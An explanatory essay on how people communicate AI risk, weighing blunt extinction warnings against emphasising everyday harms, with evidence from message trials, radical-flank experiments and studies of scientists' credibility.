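The best approach depends on the speaker's goal. The National Academies list five goals, including sharing the excitement of science, changing people's behaviour and learning from their concerns. A forum author may want to persuade readers, while a journalist usually wants to inform them. For each finding, the table suggests a change suited to the communicator's job. Most of these suggestions come from research on other subjects, and researchers have not yet tested them in communication about AI.

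| Finding | Forum author | LinkedIn professional | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| More facts rarely settle a disagreement | Ask outsiders what they object to before explaining more | Ask staff what has gone wrong with AI at work before writing a policy | Interview people who use a system as well as those who built it |
| People care how far experts agree | Give the spread of survey answers beside your own p(doom) | Don't write "experts agree" about extinction; name the survey and its year | When quoting two experts, say how common each view is |
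| Ranges cost less trust than vague caveats | Explain how you arrived at a range | Replace "there are uncertainties" with what nobody knows yet | Keep the range and the time period in the story |
| Frightened people need something to do | Name a step that an outsider could take, and admit how little it may achieve | Tell colleagues how to report an AI error | Report what people can do, without campaigning for it |
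| Opinions can become badges | Leave out labels such as "doomer" | Discuss a risk as a problem at work, not a party matter | Don't describe a worry as left-wing or right-wing without data |
| Rival experts share problems | Cite ethics papers on the same problem | Have fairness and security staff review the same tool together | Ask both camps about one real system |

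## Should a speaker say the same thing to every audience?

Few people who campaign on AI risk object to a speaker rewording a warning for each audience, as long as its claims stay the same. Campaigners disagree about how much a speaker may leave out or tone down, and about whether doing so works. Experiments on climate and animal rights campaigns give some guidance, but researchers have barely tested the question with AI.

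### Four ways to adapt a message

A hypothetical researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2050. She also worries about biased hiring software and about what chatbots tell teenagers. The table shows four ways she could adapt her message, with invented quotations.

| | On a forum | On LinkedIn | In a news interview | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | "I put 10% on extinction from misaligned AI by 2050." | "I think there's a 10% chance that AI with goals we didn't intend will kill everyone by 2050." | "I'd say there's a one-in-ten chance that we build AI with the wrong goals and it kills everyone by 2050." | Only the wording |
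| Choosing what to stress | "Our tests may miss dangerous abilities." | "We should audit our hiring software for bias." | "Some chatbots have given teenagers dangerous advice." | The subject |
| Softening | "Extinction by 2050 isn't impossible." | "Advanced AI poses some long-term challenges." | "In very unlikely cases, AI could do serious harm." | How likely or how bad the danger sounds |
| Saying what she doesn't believe | "I no longer think extinction is a real possibility." | "Our industry has this risk under control." | "AI will definitely kill us all by 2030." | The claim, which she thinks is false |

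It is hard to reword a claim for a different audience without changing its meaning. A speaker who writes "my p(doom) is 10%" on a forum and then tells a television audience that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has changed the claim, because p(doom) often includes catastrophes that some people survive.

Speakers have to choose what to stress because they can't mention everything in a short interview. Whether the choice is honest depends partly on the question. Suppose an interviewer asks a speaker which danger worries her most, and she names the harm chatbots do to teenagers even though another danger worries her more. She is saying something she doesn't believe. The same answer would be honest if the interviewer had asked about harms that have already happened.

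People who worry about AI also feel pressure to exaggerate. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI, corrects misconceptions about how much data centres harm the environment. He writes that many people ask why he doesn't go along with the misconceptions for the sake of AI safety.

### The case for bluntness

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that people who fear extinction should say so, especially if they work in AI policy. He thinks listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and treat the belief as embarrassing too. At one dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, perhaps starting within three years.

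Soares also thinks softening a warning makes people suspicious. His example is SB 1047, the California bill the governor vetoed. He says the bill more or less asked AI companies for annual safety reports, an odd response to something that might kill everyone. Meanwhile, politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance were describing AI regulation as a gift to China or to big technology companies, and Soares concluded that they hadn't understood what the bill's supporters feared. A friend of his who helped write the bill thought instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

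His main evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and few celebrities replied to cold emails. The endorsements show that some influential people will take a blunt argument seriously, but not that a milder book would have done worse.

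Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem, which he says is compatible with being polite. It doesn't require an extreme opinion. One commenter who rejects the claim in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still agreed that people should state whatever they believe without shame. Another warned against treating a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't share it, because listeners may then feel they aren't allowed to disagree. Soares accepted that speakers should consider what their listeners already think.

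Engagious's focus groups offer some support for that advice. The August script included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by comparing the risk with films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious thinks the admission may have given them a familiar reference point. But the same script also added the story of the Hugging Face hack, so nobody can tell how much the admission helped.

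Jacob Coxon made a more serious charge when he resigned from Anthropic. In posts reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the people who know the technology best have been giving the public a softened version of their views. Coxon named nobody, so outsiders can't check how common this is. Some of his colleagues voiced similar fears publicly within hours, which makes the charge more plausible.

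### The case for restraint

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks warnings of extinction are squeezing out people like him, who dismiss that risk but take other AI risks seriously. He feels particularly exposed because he supports open models, which anyone can download, and expects governments to restrict them severely if someone uses one to attack a company.

Lambert also doubts that sincere insiders are reliable. He says many staff at the leading AI companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch, and that working there would distort anyone's sense of technical progress. If he is right, encouraging them to be blunter would spread their mistakes more widely.

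Lambert and Soares disagree strongly about the danger, but less about how to talk about it. Lambert complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, and credits Evan Hubinger with at least being clear when he wrote "kill all humans". Lambert is just as blunt about his own view. He mainly objects that the wrong beliefs have reached the public, which softer wording wouldn't fix.

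Failed predictions are a separate problem. When Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, discussed the risk with friends and family, they often replied that people always predict disaster from new technology and it never comes. Every warning that gives a date may add another example. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If humanity is still here in 2031, many people will say the AI builders were wrong, even though "could" allows for humanity's survival.

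Speakers who give probabilities can still look like false prophets. Someone who correctly puts the chance of extinction at 10% should expect to look like one nine times out of ten. A warning can also look false because people acted on it and averted the harm. Wilson's impression from conversations was that some sceptics softened when he argued that worldwide concern had helped to reduce the danger from nuclear technology.

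A speaker can limit the damage by adding predictions that people can check sooner. She might say which dangerous abilities she expects AI models to have within two years, and what would make her less worried. This gives critics more chances to prove her wrong, but also gives the public a better reason to believe her if she is right.

### Does starting with everyday harms hide anything?

Some campaigners recommend talking about everyday harms before extinction, or instead of it. Trippenbach and colleagues gave this advice after warnings of extinction came last in their message test. A technology founder makes a similar case on the EA Forum in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), citing a trial by Social Change Lab, a British research organisation.

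In March 2026 the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. These are some of the scores:

| Harm | Score on the lab's index |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which harm made people sign. The trial also predates the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that until Coxon's posts, much of the backlash against AI was about concerns such as lost jobs and power bills. By the afternoon after the posts, Senator Chris Murphy was accusing AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first".

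The founder also compares a London protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people joined the protest, and over 1,800 signed the petition, which stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a march, and a local project is far easier to stop than a worldwide industry.

Politicians may respond differently from the public. The same post credits ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, with using talk of extinction to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. This fits Soares's experience at dinner, though nobody tested whether another argument would have persuaded more of them.

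The main objection to starting with everyday harms is that it can hide what the campaigners care about most. A mother who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots may feel used if she learns that its organisers mainly want to stop superintelligence. The campaign could also split. Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that most public support for regulating AI doesn't come from the safety field's arguments, so a mass movement would contain people with very different motives. They might agree on an age limit for chatbots but disagree about halting AI research.

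Campaigners can reply that they are changing the order of their arguments without hiding any of them. The Engagious script began with jobs and children but went on to say that AI itself could threaten humanity. Many campaigners also care about both kinds of harm. And some people will join a movement only if it is concerned with harms that are already visible. A commenter on the founder's post would join a movement like that, but not one devoted to the risk of extinction, which the commenter thinks is "massively overblown".

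The founder adds that a narrow harm can lead to a broad law. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers much more than such content, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. This is one favourable example, and it concerns online content rather than losing control of AI.

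The reply works only if the audience hears the rest. Engagious's participants sat through the whole script, but someone who reads a LinkedIn post about hiring software may never see the researcher's next post. She could add a sentence saying she also worries about much worse outcomes, with a link to her reasons. Nobody has tested whether that sentence would put readers off.

Everyday harms are also easy to exaggerate. The environmental message did best in the British trial, but *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* argues that people already think data centres are much worse for the environment than they are. It also accuses companies of blaming AI for layoffs that AI didn't cause, and warns that such fears lead to bad rules. A campaigner who chooses the most effective message may be tempted to repeat things she knows are false.

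### Do extreme groups help or hurt moderates?

Even if blunt warnings put people off, they could help the movement's moderates by making them look reasonable. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its "radical flank". A radical flank may instead hurt moderates if the public comes to see the whole movement as extreme.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about a campaign group with either moderate or radical aims, and either moderate or radical tactics. They then read about a second, moderate group, described to everyone in the same words.

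In the climate experiment, the first group wanted to end fossil fuel use either gradually over 15 years or within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at fossil fuel employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was 69.3 when the first group was peaceful and 73.2 when it was violent. The animal rights experiment had a similar result. The effect size (the difference divided by the typical spread of answers) was about 0.14 in both experiments, below the usual threshold for a small effect.

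Radical aims, however, made little difference to support for the moderate group, which averaged about 71 in the climate experiment whichever aim the first group had. Soares's demand for a halt to superintelligence is a radical aim, but he pursues it by writing books and giving talks. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that he makes moderates more popular or, as Lambert fears, less popular.

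Extreme groups do tend to lose support, though their cause may suffer less. In six earlier experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma*, extreme protests made people identify less with the movement. Two of the researchers behind those experiments also worked on the radical flank study. In a study reported in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), disruptive protests reduced support for the activists but increased concern about climate change.

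Simpson and colleagues point out that reading about two groups in quick succession makes the contrast between them clearer. Outside an experiment, people may hear about the groups months apart, and opponents may insist that the groups are the same. That could weaken or even reverse the effect. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, adds that earlier experiments described radical activists neutrally, but real coverage is often slanted.

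No published experiment appears to have tested radical flanks in AI campaigns. A funding proposal from Social Change Lab's director to study how to mobilise people on AI stated that "virtually no empirical research" on the subject existed (Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*). The lab's British trial fills part of that gap, but it compared harms rather than campaign groups.

AI campaigns already face this problem. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist said to belong to Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates may gain more when they distance themselves from radicals in this way, but did not test the idea.

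Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that raising the alarm too early could also lead to violence. It discusses an attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and AI safety insiders condemned, and argues that such violence may have been foreseeable because the field warned people of extinction before building a broad movement that could turn their fear into political action. One attack can't establish this, but the attack is a reason to pair a blunt warning with something lawful that people can do.

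### Does speaking out cost researchers credibility?

Researchers may soften their warnings because they fear that activism will make them look biased. Experiments on how people judge environmental scientists suggest that activism harms their credibility only slightly. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed 491 Americans two profiles of scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and spoke to the media. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but found both equally persuasive.

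In a second experiment, 636 people compared a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. The activist again got worse ratings, and people also trusted the activist's field less.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found no loss of scientists' credibility among 2,856 Americans who read about climate protests. But they compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who only endorsed it, and didn't include one who stayed out of politics. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a scientist may lose a little credibility by taking any side and no more by joining a protest. The scientist's involvement also didn't increase support for the protesters or reduce support for oil and gas drilling, so it may do less good than activists hope.

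A scientist's credibility can also depend on what they recommend. Thürmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility when they recommended education campaigns, but not when they recommended regulation. *Advocacy*, which reports interviews with 47 climate scientists, cites evidence that climate scientists can support widely accepted measures without losing credibility, but that supporting some specific policies is riskier. An AI researcher who calls for better safety tests may therefore risk less credibility than one who calls for a worldwide halt.

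None of these experiments involved AI researchers, many of whom work for the companies they warn about. In one survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans thought scientists should take an active part in policy debates.

### When private remarks become public

Speakers who tell different audiences different things rely on those audiences never comparing what they heard. Context collapse makes this risky, because anyone can screenshot a forum post or a private chat and show it to people it wasn't meant for. Private remarks can also spread without a screenshot. Coxon told X's users what his colleagues said in private, and drew more than 100 million views.

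Suppose the researcher in the table gives her 10% estimate on a forum but writes about "long-term challenges" on LinkedIn, and a journalist publishes the two posts side by side. Clients may think she hid a danger from them, while sceptics may think she exaggerates on the forum to impress her friends. She has to explain why she said two different things, and even a truthful explanation will sound like an excuse. If she had reworded her estimate for LinkedIn without changing it, the journalist would have found the same claim in both posts.

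Choosing different subjects for different audiences is easier to defend, provided the speaker gives her full view when someone asks. Linking to that view from her profile also helps, because a client or reporter can then find it without a leak.

Fear of leaks can also make people less candid in private. If a company's researchers stop telling one another how worried they are, managers may learn of a danger too late.

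Saying the same thing to every audience doesn't protect a speaker from selective quotation. Hubinger put his reassurance about present models in a separate post, and the headlines left it out. He could have written in one post, "Today's models are low-risk, but I think there's a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years." An editor could still cut the first half, but a screenshot of the post would include it.
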